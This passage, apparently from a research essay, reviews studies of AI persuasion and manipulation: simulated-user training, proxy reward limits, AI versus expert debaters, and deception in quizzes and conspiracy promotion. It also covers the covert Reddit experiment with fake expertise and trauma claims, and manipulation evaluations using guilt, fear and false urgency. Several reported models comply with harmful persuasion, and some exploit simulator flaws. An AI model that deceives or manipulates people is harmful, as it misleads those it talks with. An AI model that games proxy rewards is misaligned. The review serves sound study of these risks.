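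The system earned higher predicted rewards when it used the personality estimates. But the predictions explained only about 15% of the variation among real donors in donations, 6% in changes of mind and 1.5% in agreement. A system can score higher on predictions this weak without raising any more money. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on predicted rewards without checking them against human feedback. They also tried to penalise changes of mind. Simulation applies that penalty immediately, without waiting for people to back out, but its accuracy is still limited by the real data on who later did.

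The strongest simulated result comes from *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave each simulated listener a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being pushed. Pressure and repetition were meant to make the listener more stubborn. After each reply, they asked the listener model three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal, and then deleted the questions from the conversation. The change in its answers became part of the reward for that message. Researchers can't do this with people, who would remember the questions.

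With this training, a model with 4 billion parameters got full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The best of the untrained models, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 25.8%. When training rewarded only the final outcome and the overall quality of the conversation, the model got 35.8%. It got only 19.2% when training rewarded just the listener's growing openness, because it made listeners receptive without getting them to commit.

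This looks more like skill than anything in the earlier studies. The trained model usually began by asking what worried the listener, then presented detailed plans and asked for a decision, although nobody had told it to work in that order. It also beat the untrained models with two listener models it hadn't been trained against, reaching agreement rates of 45% and 75%. Unlike Cheng and You's model, which stayed well behind the best models in its comparison, this one beat every untrained model it was compared with, though none of those was among the strongest available by then.

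But the listeners followed written rules, whichever model played them. They couldn't accept until the persuader had made a concrete request, and they ended conversations that went in circles. Much of the gain came from getting more listeners to reach a decision. The share left undecided fell from 39.2% under the outcome-and-quality training to 17.5%, while rejections were at least as common as for most of the other models. A persuader that has learned to meet those rules will do well against any model that follows them. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether it would do well with people.

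Finding out would also be affordable. The training used at most about 14,400 conversations. The same number with real people would cost about $43,000, at nine minutes each and $20 an hour. Real people would give noisier feedback, and the developer would lose the hidden questions, so training might take many times more conversations. A large company could pay even a hundred times as much, or about $4.3 million.

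### When trained models meet people

An assistant's gains against unfamiliar simulated users can still disappear with real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of the same small assistant against different simulators, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants while writing blog posts, stories and personal statements. The study tested helpfulness, not persuasion, but it used a design that the persuasion studies lack.

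One simulator was an ordinary language model told to act as a user. Training against it raised an assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In conversations with people, the trained assistant won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. The researchers built another simulator by training the same language model on messages that people had sent to chatbots. An assistant trained against this simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant.

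The first assistant had also improved against the second simulator, which it hadn't trained against, from 60.9 to 72.9. By the standard of Cheng and You, and of Liu and colleagues, its learning had transferred, but people still didn't prefer it. A persuader that does better against several simulated listeners may therefore be no better with people.

El and Zou's customers were also language models playing a part, yet their sales model did improve with people. The length of the exchange may explain the difference. A simulated customer only has to choose between two finished paragraphs, while a simulated user in a conversation has to keep producing messages like those a person would send. When Suh and colleagues tested assistants against the simulator built from real messages, the gap between an assistant trained on that simulator and one trained on a role-playing model widened as conversations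 went on. This problem would affect manipulation that depends on building trust more than it would affect a product description.

Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to behave manipulatively without live human feedback. Practice on simulated users can also make a model more persuasive to real people, but the only human test of this used short sales pitches, almost none of which contained misrepresentation. Nobody in these studies trained a model to manipulate simulated users and then measured whether it became better at manipulating real people.

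Suh and colleagues' better simulator didn't need live feedback either, but it did need many real conversations. A developer building an equivalent for manipulation would want records of how people respond to manipulation attempts, including when they become suspicious and leave. Ordinary chatbot logs contain few such conversations.

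## Testing whether simulated users respond as people do

Training compares several replies to the same message and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A simulated user is therefore useful insofar as it ranks replies by how strongly they would affect real people. Many errors that leave the ranking unchanged do little harm. For example, if a simulator overstates the effect of every reply by ten points, the model still learns the same thing. A simulator could also rank replies well even if its own writing is stiff. But if it ranks them at random, the model learns nothing about persuasion, even when the simulator's messages pass for a person's.

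Realistic messages from simulated users matter more in long conversations, because a model can't learn to win back a suspicious person if its simulated users never become suspicious.

### How good the ranking has to be

Suppose a simulator scores n candidate replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores and the replies' true effects on people are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the average true effect rises in a straight line with the score), then:

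average gain in true effect = ρ × E[max of n]

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the replies' true effects. ρ is the correlation between the simulator's scores and the true effects, and E[max of n] is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. The formula works because replies that score one standard deviation above the mean have true effects that average ρ standard deviations above the mean.

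| Correlation with true effects | Gain from best of 12 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who tries 1,000 replies on a simulator with a correlation of 0.25 can do as well as one who tries 12 on a simulator with a correlation of 0.5. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points on an attitude scale, both gain about 1.6 points. Simulated reactions are cheap, so a mediocre simulator might be good enough, which is a strong argument against the bottleneck claim. But if the simulator's correlation is zero, the developer gains nothing, however many replies it scores.

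This correlation is hard to measure from single reactions. In the Levers study, people's attitude changes had a standard deviation of about 15.5 points. If true effects vary by only 2 points, a simulator that predicted every reply's average effect perfectly would still have a correlation of just 0.13 with individual people's reactions. Averaging the reactions of 60 people to each reply would raise that maximum to 0.71. For 100 replies, this would take 6,000 conversations. At nine minutes each and $20 an hour, wages would come to about $18,000. A developer could check a simulator of ordinary political persuasion quite cheaply this way, but most published comparisons use individual reactions, so we should expect them to report low correlations even for accurate simulators.

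### Whether the same arguments convince models and people

The most direct evidence comes from the ChangeMyView forum, where users mark the comments that changed their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compiled 3,016 pairs of comments, each with one that changed the original poster's view and one that didn't, both on the same post. Eight models then played the poster and judged each comment separately on whether it would change the poster's view.

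The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Half of the comments had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the real posters about 58.9% of the time, for a kappa of 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, agreed about 54% of the time, for a kappa of 0.079. By the usual convention, both count as "slight" agreement.

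These figures translate very roughly to correlations of about 0.12 to 0.28, the measure used in the table, if each yes or no comes from an underlying bell-curve score cut at the middle. Choosing the best of 12 replies would then gain 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations. The correlation with average effects could be higher, because each verdict came from a single poster. A yes-or-no answer also can't show which of two accepted comments a model rated stronger, and training depends on that comparison.

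The strongest cues, greater length and links, helped a comment with both the posters and the models. But posters were more likely to change their minds when a comment brought in material far from the original post, while comments that stayed close to it did better with the models. Confident wording helped with posters but had no measurable effect on the models. Words such as "we" and "our" hurt a comment with the models but had no measurable effect on posters.

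The models also gave too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility, such as claims of personal experience or expertise. Comments that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of the simulated ones. That comparison covers only about 60 comments, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, a persuader trained on these models would learn to use emotional appeals too little and cite credentials too much, perhaps including invented ones. This error could matter for manipulation, which often works through fear, guilt or affection, although the forum's arguments are mostly ordinary persuasion.

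Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. A persuader that does well against several simulated listeners may therefore just be exploiting the listeners' shared mistakes.

All eight models became more resistant to persuasion when they were instructed to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's wrong acceptances of failed comments fell from 37.6% to 8.6% of all its judgements, while its wrong rejections rose from 8.0% to 38.2%. The shift was larger for comments that used logical argument than for those that didn't, so the choice of instructions could change what a persuader learns in training, whereas a uniform shift would not.

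*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models rank comments as people do. The researchers asked 391 British people for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then played each participant, using that person's background, personality scores and starting opinion.

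Five of the six models reproduced people's final opinions without a systematic lean in either direction. But their rankings of the comments were unrelated to those of the people they were simulating. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, ranged from −0.036 to 0.020. A simulator can therefore get the average opinion right and still be useless for choosing between arguments.

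Part of the problem was that people disagreed with each other about which comments were convincing, while each model tended to prefer the same ones whoever it was playing. Even a simulator that knew people's average ranking would have scored low on this test. Adding demographic and personality details didn't consistently help the three models the researchers tried this on. Starting opinions did matter. When the models had to guess them from the other details, all six failed to reproduce people's final views.

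*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from comparing a model's choices between pairs of arguments with people's choices. The model agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. A majority is easier to predict than an individual, so this doesn't show that the model was a better judge than a person. The model's choices correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument, close to the 0.5 in the example. However, the reported significance levels imply only about 50 pairs, which would put the correlation between about 0.25 and 0.68. The people also judged which argument was more persuasive, and political professionals' poor forecasts suggest that such judgements don't reliably predict what changes minds.

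These results are consistent if models can predict to some extent which arguments people prefer on average, but can predict very little about what will persuade a particular person. Predicting average preferences could be enough for mass persuasion, since personal information added little in the Levers study. Difficulty predicting individual responses would be a more serious weakness for manipulation that depends on finding one person's vulnerability.

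Models also conform to group opinion too readily. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models simulate 341 participants from an earlier experiment about political beliefs. Each participant rated a statement, saw other people's ratings and could then change their own. The models changed their ratings more than people did, and 11 of the 12 moved more consistently towards the group. Their changes only weakly tracked those of the people they were simulating. An AI trained to persuade these models would probably learn to overuse the claim that everyone else already agrees.

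### Simulators with explicit beliefs

Some researchers have tried to fix these problems by giving the simulated person a set of beliefs that changes according to fixed rules. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first studied how people's beliefs change during a conversation. Participants talked with GPT-5 and reported their agreement with a statement after each of its messages. About half barely changed their answers, while the others shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

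The simulator represents a person's belief in the main statement and a few supporting beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that short videos damage attention is more likely to think that social media makes people stupid. When the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into separate claims, a mathematical rule nudges the relevant beliefs up or down based on each claim, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

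The results show why realistic behaviour is a poor test of a simulator. GPT-5.4 read the conversations and belief reports and rated how human the simulated person seemed, from 0 to 100. The new simulator scored 81, real people scored 80, and two simulators without the belief rule scored 64 and 65. But when the researchers started each simulator with a real person's beliefs and used it to predict that person's outcome, the new simulator's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.145 for both of the others. The improvement would be about a quarter of a point if outcomes were scored from 0 to 100. Predicting a person's outcome from that of another person who started with similar beliefs gave a slightly larger error, 0.151, so differences between people probably account for most of the error in every case. The test used one statement and 76 people, and Moore and colleagues call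 it a pilot.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took their rules from psychology and economics. One of them, Grether's model, describes how someone combines an existing belief with new evidence:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for rational updating. When β is below 1, the person underreacts to evidence. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 25% chance that a defendant is guilty (odds of 1 to 3), then hears evidence that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Under Bayes' rule, the juror's estimate rises to 75%. With β at 0.5, the juror treats the evidence as only three times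 as likely, and the estimate rises to 50%.

To compare the models with people, Cheng and colleagues used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. They estimated α and β for each court session from its verdicts, then gave those values to language models playing the court. With the stronger models, this method matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7 to 9.1% better than describing the judge's character did. Some advantage is expected because the values came from the court's own verdicts. Predicting a verdict from the evidence is also a different task from predicting which way of presenting that evidence will work best.

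Cheng and colleagues also trained small models to follow the rules, which reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5% in cases outside their training range. That error measures distance from the equations' answers, so we can't tell from it whether the models became more like people. In another test, where the listeners were also models, persuaders trained against a mixture of decision-makers changed beliefs 2.5 to 12% more than persuaders trained against purely rational ones.

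### How simulated users differ in ordinary conversations

Larger comparisons exist outside persuasion. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then had 31 simulators attempt the same tasks with the same AI agent. They combined six measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely each simulator matched people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while comparing separate groups of people with each other gave 92.7.

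The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. The simulated customers tended to provide all the necessary details at once, and when something went wrong they tried another approach instead of complaining. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

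The simulated feedback was also too positive. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human customers, its scores were much higher for how human-like the agent was, higher for willingness to use it again, and slightly lower for task success. Generous ratings are a problem for training when nearly every reply scores high, because the scores then differ too little to learn from. Otherwise, they may just raise every reply's score equally, which isn't a problem.

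The researchers instructed a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its behaviour improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulators reproduce the full range of user behaviour. The researchers took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, had 24 simulators pursue the same goals, and grouped the real and simulated conversations by the user's behaviour. They then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference. Two sets of real users differed by 0.02 to 0.03, while simulated users differed from real ones by 0.25 to 0.61 on coding and 0.41 to 0.66 on writing.

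One of the best simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed to reproduce users who were terse, businesslike or commanding, and added enthusiasm, thanks and polite farewells that real users didn't express. Mixing conversations from two simulators that behaved differently brought the range of behavior closer to that of real users, but only slightly for the best pair. On coding, Gemini and GPT-5.4 each scored 0.25 alone and 0.23 combined, where a lower score means a closer match to real users.

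The users missing from simulations are the important ones for a persuader. It is hard to tell what someone thinks when they answer in three words, and a suspicious person may stop replying. A persuader that has practised mostly on talkative, grateful users will have little experience with either.

A more capable language model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user. Suh and colleagues found that training an assistant against a role-playing model didn't improve its work with real people. Using more capable role-playing models didn't produce clearly better assistants on a test built from real chatbot conversations. Enlarging a simulator trained on real users' messages did help. An assistant trained against the 32-billion-parameter version beat one trained against the 14-billion-parameter version in 56.8% of comparisons.

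Training a simulator on real data helps mainly when the data resembles the task. Zhou and colleagues tested four simulators trained specially to imitate users or people, and all four scored well below the best general models on customer service. In Mehri and colleagues' study, two of the same simulators were among the closest to real users on coding or writing, though one had been trained on conversations that overlapped with the test. A simulator that works for essays or refunds may therefore not work for fraud.

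In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that existing simulated users give in too easily to an agent that pressures them. They built 220 test cases in which an agent used tactics such as creating false urgency or pointing to what the user had already invested. On their measure of vulnerability, where lower is better, a small Qwen model scored 86.4, or 31.4 when it reasoned before answering. They also trained two simulators to recognise and resist such tactics, and the larger one scored 4.5.

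A simulator can also be too resistant to be realistic. Real people sometimes give in to false urgency, so a simulator that almost never does would lead a persuader to underestimate that tactic. A realistic simulator would have to give in to each tactic about as often as people do, and finding those rates would require data on real people under pressure.

### When the persuader finds the simulator's mistakes

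The proxy formula assumes that the correlation is the same for the highest-scoring replies as for ordinary ones. Even if that is true, most of a high score can be error. With a correlation of 0.25 and 1,000 replies, the top reply's simulator score is 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its true effect is only 0.81 standard deviations above average. The developer still gains something, because the simulator's errors are harmless noise.

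Heavy optimisation breaks this assumption by searching for replies that the simulator gets badly wrong. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, but one reply in 10,000 uses a trick that the simulator scores at 6 standard deviations above average, although its true effect is one standard deviation below average. If a reply with that trick is among the candidates, it will almost always get the highest score.

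| Replies tried | Chance that the trick is among them | Average gain in true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | −1.00 |

More searching helps the persuader at first, but eventually makes it do worse than picking a reply at random. The simulator's score rises throughout, so it doesn't show the decline. Testing the simulator on a few thousand ordinary replies probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, because most likely none of them would use the trick, and the correlation would still be about 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reach this point quickly because it makes the trick more common as soon as the model first uses it.

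Moore and colleagues tested five strong language models on 27 statements, alongside a persuader that only repeated that the statement was true, or false. Against one of the simulators without the belief rule, the repeater was the second most persuasive of the six, and against the other it was the most persuasive. It came last against the simulator with explicit beliefs. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left a simulated person's agreement at 3%, while repetition raised it to 92%. The researchers assumed that repetition wouldn't work on people, which seems safe for four messages in a row.

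A developer who trained against either of those simpler simulators could end up with a model that repeats itself, which would be easy to see and correct. If a simulator instead gave too much weight to credentials or to other people's opinions, the flaw would be harder to notice, because the resulting messages would look like reasonable attempts at persuasion. A model that learns to exploit a simulator's flaws could still harm people. Its tricks may also work on some of them, and it could learn to lie because its simulated listeners never check its claims.

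Suh and colleagues note that a simulator has to stay realistic as the model in training changes, and suggest that retraining the simulator along the way could help. If new tactics keep appearing, the developer will need people's reactions to them, so some live feedback is hard to avoid, though the developer may not need much. Comparing two versions of the model on real people to within one point takes about 7,000 conversations and $21,000 in wages, so a company training ordinary persuasion could afford to do this after every round. For manipulation, each check would mean trying a potentially more manipulative model on real people, which is a much stronger reason to expect a bottleneck than the expense.

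### What automated persuasion tests measure

Developers also use simulated listeners to test finished models. Automated tests can measure whether a model tries to persuade someone or whether it succeeds, but attempts are much easier to measure.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures only whether models try to persuade. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, the researchers ask a model to persuade a simulated user of a claim, and another model judges whether its messages try to do so. The 600 topics range from harmless opinions to serious crimes. The researchers chose this design because experiments on people would be expensive and often unethical, and because they don't trust simulated changes of belief.

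Many models complied with requests to persuade even on harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious, still attempted persuasion in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused 10 to 40% of the clearly harmful requests, but almost none after the researchers retrained it to ignore its safeguards. These models are now old, and the results can change quickly. After the researchers told Google about the problem, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics less often, by more than 50 percentage points.

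This kind of test needs much less from its simulated user, which only has to keep the conversation going. The judge doesn't have to predict whether a message would work on anyone, although it could miss a subtle attempt at persuasion. The test is therefore a reasonable measure of willingness to persuade people towards harmful ends. It doesn't measure skill, so its scores can't show whether a shortage of human feedback is limiting a model's skill.

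Tests of success depend much more on the simulator. When Moore and colleagues ranked their six persuaders against three simulated listeners, the order changed with the listener, and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked substantially less persuasive against the one with explicit beliefs. Using a model judge to compare two messages avoids the need to simulate a realistic conversation, but it measures how persuasive the judge rates the messages. A rising score on either kind of test could mean that models are getting better at persuading people or only other models.

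Automated tests of success are still useful for screening. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many systems with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Researchers can do this for persuasion about public policy with consenting participants. For fraud or emotional exploitation, they would have to replace the tests with people with something safer, such as a staged task with small stakes, which would itself be a proxy.

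## Comparing with models that were never trained to persuade

Another way to test the bottleneck claim is to measure how well models with no known persuasion training persuade real people. If they do better than people with years of practice at persuasion, a model doesn't need live practice to reach that level. It might still need live practice to improve further, or to become good at manipulation in particular.

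### AI against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The AIs were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

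| Human persuaders | Experience | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About nine years of competition on average; four were world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
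| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The experts had good reasons to try hard. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, the best individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AIs. The AIs also brought 48% of people who disagreed at the start round to supporting the position, compared with between 24% and 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

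In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is uncertain, but the AI's lead is not in doubt. However, giving away part of a small bonus is a much easier decision than handing over one's savings.

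This evidence is about persuasion rather than manipulation, since nobody told the AIs to deceive or exploit anyone. For typed conversations between strangers, it refutes the prediction that AI will have poor social skills until it can practise on people, at least if social skill means changing people's minds.

### What practice did for the human experts

The canvassers had held thousands of conversations, but they did no better than laypeople selected through a tournament after about 13 conversations. This fits the earlier finding that political professionals are poor at predicting which messages work. However, canvassers usually talk to people face to face, so some of their skill may not carry over to typed conversations.

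The coaching was a more direct test of practice. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They could also see how much each conversation had changed the other person's view. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

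The coaching arm shows that a few hours of study and practice do little for people who are already good at persuasion, but it is weak evidence about what a model could learn from far more feedback. The debaters got very little usable feedback. Each had about 20 earlier conversations to review, and if the results were as noisy as in the Levers study, even the average over all 20 would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The debaters could hardly have learned which of their own tactics worked.

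The debaters also had no way to type as many factual claims as the AIs, even if they knew it would help, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Their 54% increase took them from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5, while the AIs averaged about 37.

### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by making an AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, as the debaters did. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, and ratings of their enjoyment of the conversation fell by about half as much.

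So the AI's advantage over experts seems to come mostly from delivering a lot of information quickly, which takes no practice with people. But even when slowed down, the AI is still very persuasive, performing as well as coached champion debaters.

The tie also suggests that the human debaters may have had a skill that the AI lacked. The slowed AI still made about 12 factual claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but only tied with them. Across all the groups in the first two experiments, human persuaders did about 1.4 points better than AIs that made the same number of claims, although this could be chance (interval −0.1 to 3.0).

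Some of the AI's lead may come from people's reluctance to argue with a machine rather than from its skill. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), everyone discussed a matter of opinion with a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Participants in the expert comparison could have guessed that they were talking to an AI when a reply of nearly 300 words arrived almost at once. They rated the slowed version as more human, so slowing the AI may have reduced its effect partly by making people more willing to argue.

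These results also fit a longer trend. Tadepalli cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven earlier studies, which found that AIs were about as persuasive as humans on average, with large differences between models. AIs seem to have become more persuasive than humans as general-purpose models improved, although the studies also differ in many other ways.

### Persuading people of wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared honest and deceptive persuasion in a quiz. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the others. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the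 answer they argued for.

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude's deception therefore lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and human deception lowered it by about 8. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than the human persuaders from the first experiment, but it was no better than them at steering people to the right answer.

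This is manipulation by deception, and the models did it without any known training for it. But the human persuaders were weaker than in the expert comparison. They were ordinary online workers who wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. The quiz takers also had no stake in the answers beyond a small payment, and often had no strong opinion to give up.

### The covert experiment on ChangeMyView

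Volunteers in a study know that someone is observing them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this by posting AI-written comments on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum without telling anyone there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that more than 30 accounts posted over 1,500 comments, some of which falsely claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. In one arm, a language model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

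None of the users had consented, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the moderators called it "psychological manipulation" and the researchers replied that the benefits outweighed the risks. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by that approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said that the committee's assessments were not binding, the committee planned stricter reviews, and the researchers had decided not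 to publish.

Their results survive in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. It reports how many comments earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view:

| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Human baseline | 2.7% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI that also had the user's guessed characteristics | 18.0% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |

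These figures probably exaggerate the AI's skill. The human baseline includes everyone who replied to a post, even those who made little effort, while another model chose each AI comment from 16 drafts. The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which removed more than half of the 1,061 they had commented on. If they didn't do the same for the human baseline, the comparison is unfair. If the three AI groups were about equal in size and every comment on a deleted post failed, the AI's overall rate would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the baseline. So the AI probably did better than the average commenter, but it's unclear by how much. An ethics board is unlikely to approve a repeat of the study.

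The last row is relevant to the bottleneck claim because that model had learned from real people's reactions and did worse than the models never trained to persuade. It may have learned the forum's habits, including its bad ones. But the training may not be the cause, because this group used only a version of GPT-4o, while the other two also used Claude and Llama models.

Even if the AI's advantage was real, we don't know how much of it came from manipulation. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the released comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a background, and 65% appealed to personal experience. They didn't test whether these comments earned more deltas than the rest.

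### Telling a model to manipulate

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation more directly, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, either by reading one-sided information cards or by talking to Gemini 3 Pro in one of two groups. Gemini had the same kind of hidden goal in both groups, but it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency, with one group and not to deceive the other. Participants then made choices that they thought had real consequences, such as giving up part of a bonus.

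In the policy studies, 30.3% of the first model's responses contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second model's. Yet the two models were about equally effective, and both were more effective than the cards. In the investment studies, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to invest their bonus. It succeeded most clearly with supplements, where it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did.

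Some tactics seemed to backfire. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to change people's views, while those that disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on a person's surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations. For example, a model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

More manipulation may not have brought much more success because these tactics don't work well on strangers in a short chat, in which case practice wouldn't help. Or the tactics may work when used at the right moment on the right person, and Gemini hadn't learned when that is. If slow feedback is the bottleneck, the second explanation should be right. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on the outcomes of its own manipulation attempts and see whether it improved, which they have good reasons not to do.

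In the same study, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. How often a model manipulates can therefore depend on who is replying, which is a reason to be careful with simulated users.

### Promoting conspiracy theories

These models seem to lie more easily than they apply emotional pressure. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments it was allowed to invent evidence.

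Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. A version with its safeguards removed had about the same effect, unsurprisingly, since the standard version already promoted the theory in 97% of conversations. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. The participants were different, so the comparison with GPT-4o is rough, but the newer models seem to be more persuasive without any known practice.

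GPT-5.2 was the exception. It argued for the conspiracy in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in it fell by 14 points on average. This result reflects its willingness to mislead people more than its skill.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its success in promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its success in debunking them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory. But even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before. False claims, or something that went with them, therefore seem to account for about a third of GPT-4o's original success in promoting the theories.

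The Levers study found no benefit from telling a model to invent evidence, perhaps partly because there is usually plenty of true evidence for either side of a policy question, and much less for a false conspiracy theory. Even so, the model could mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

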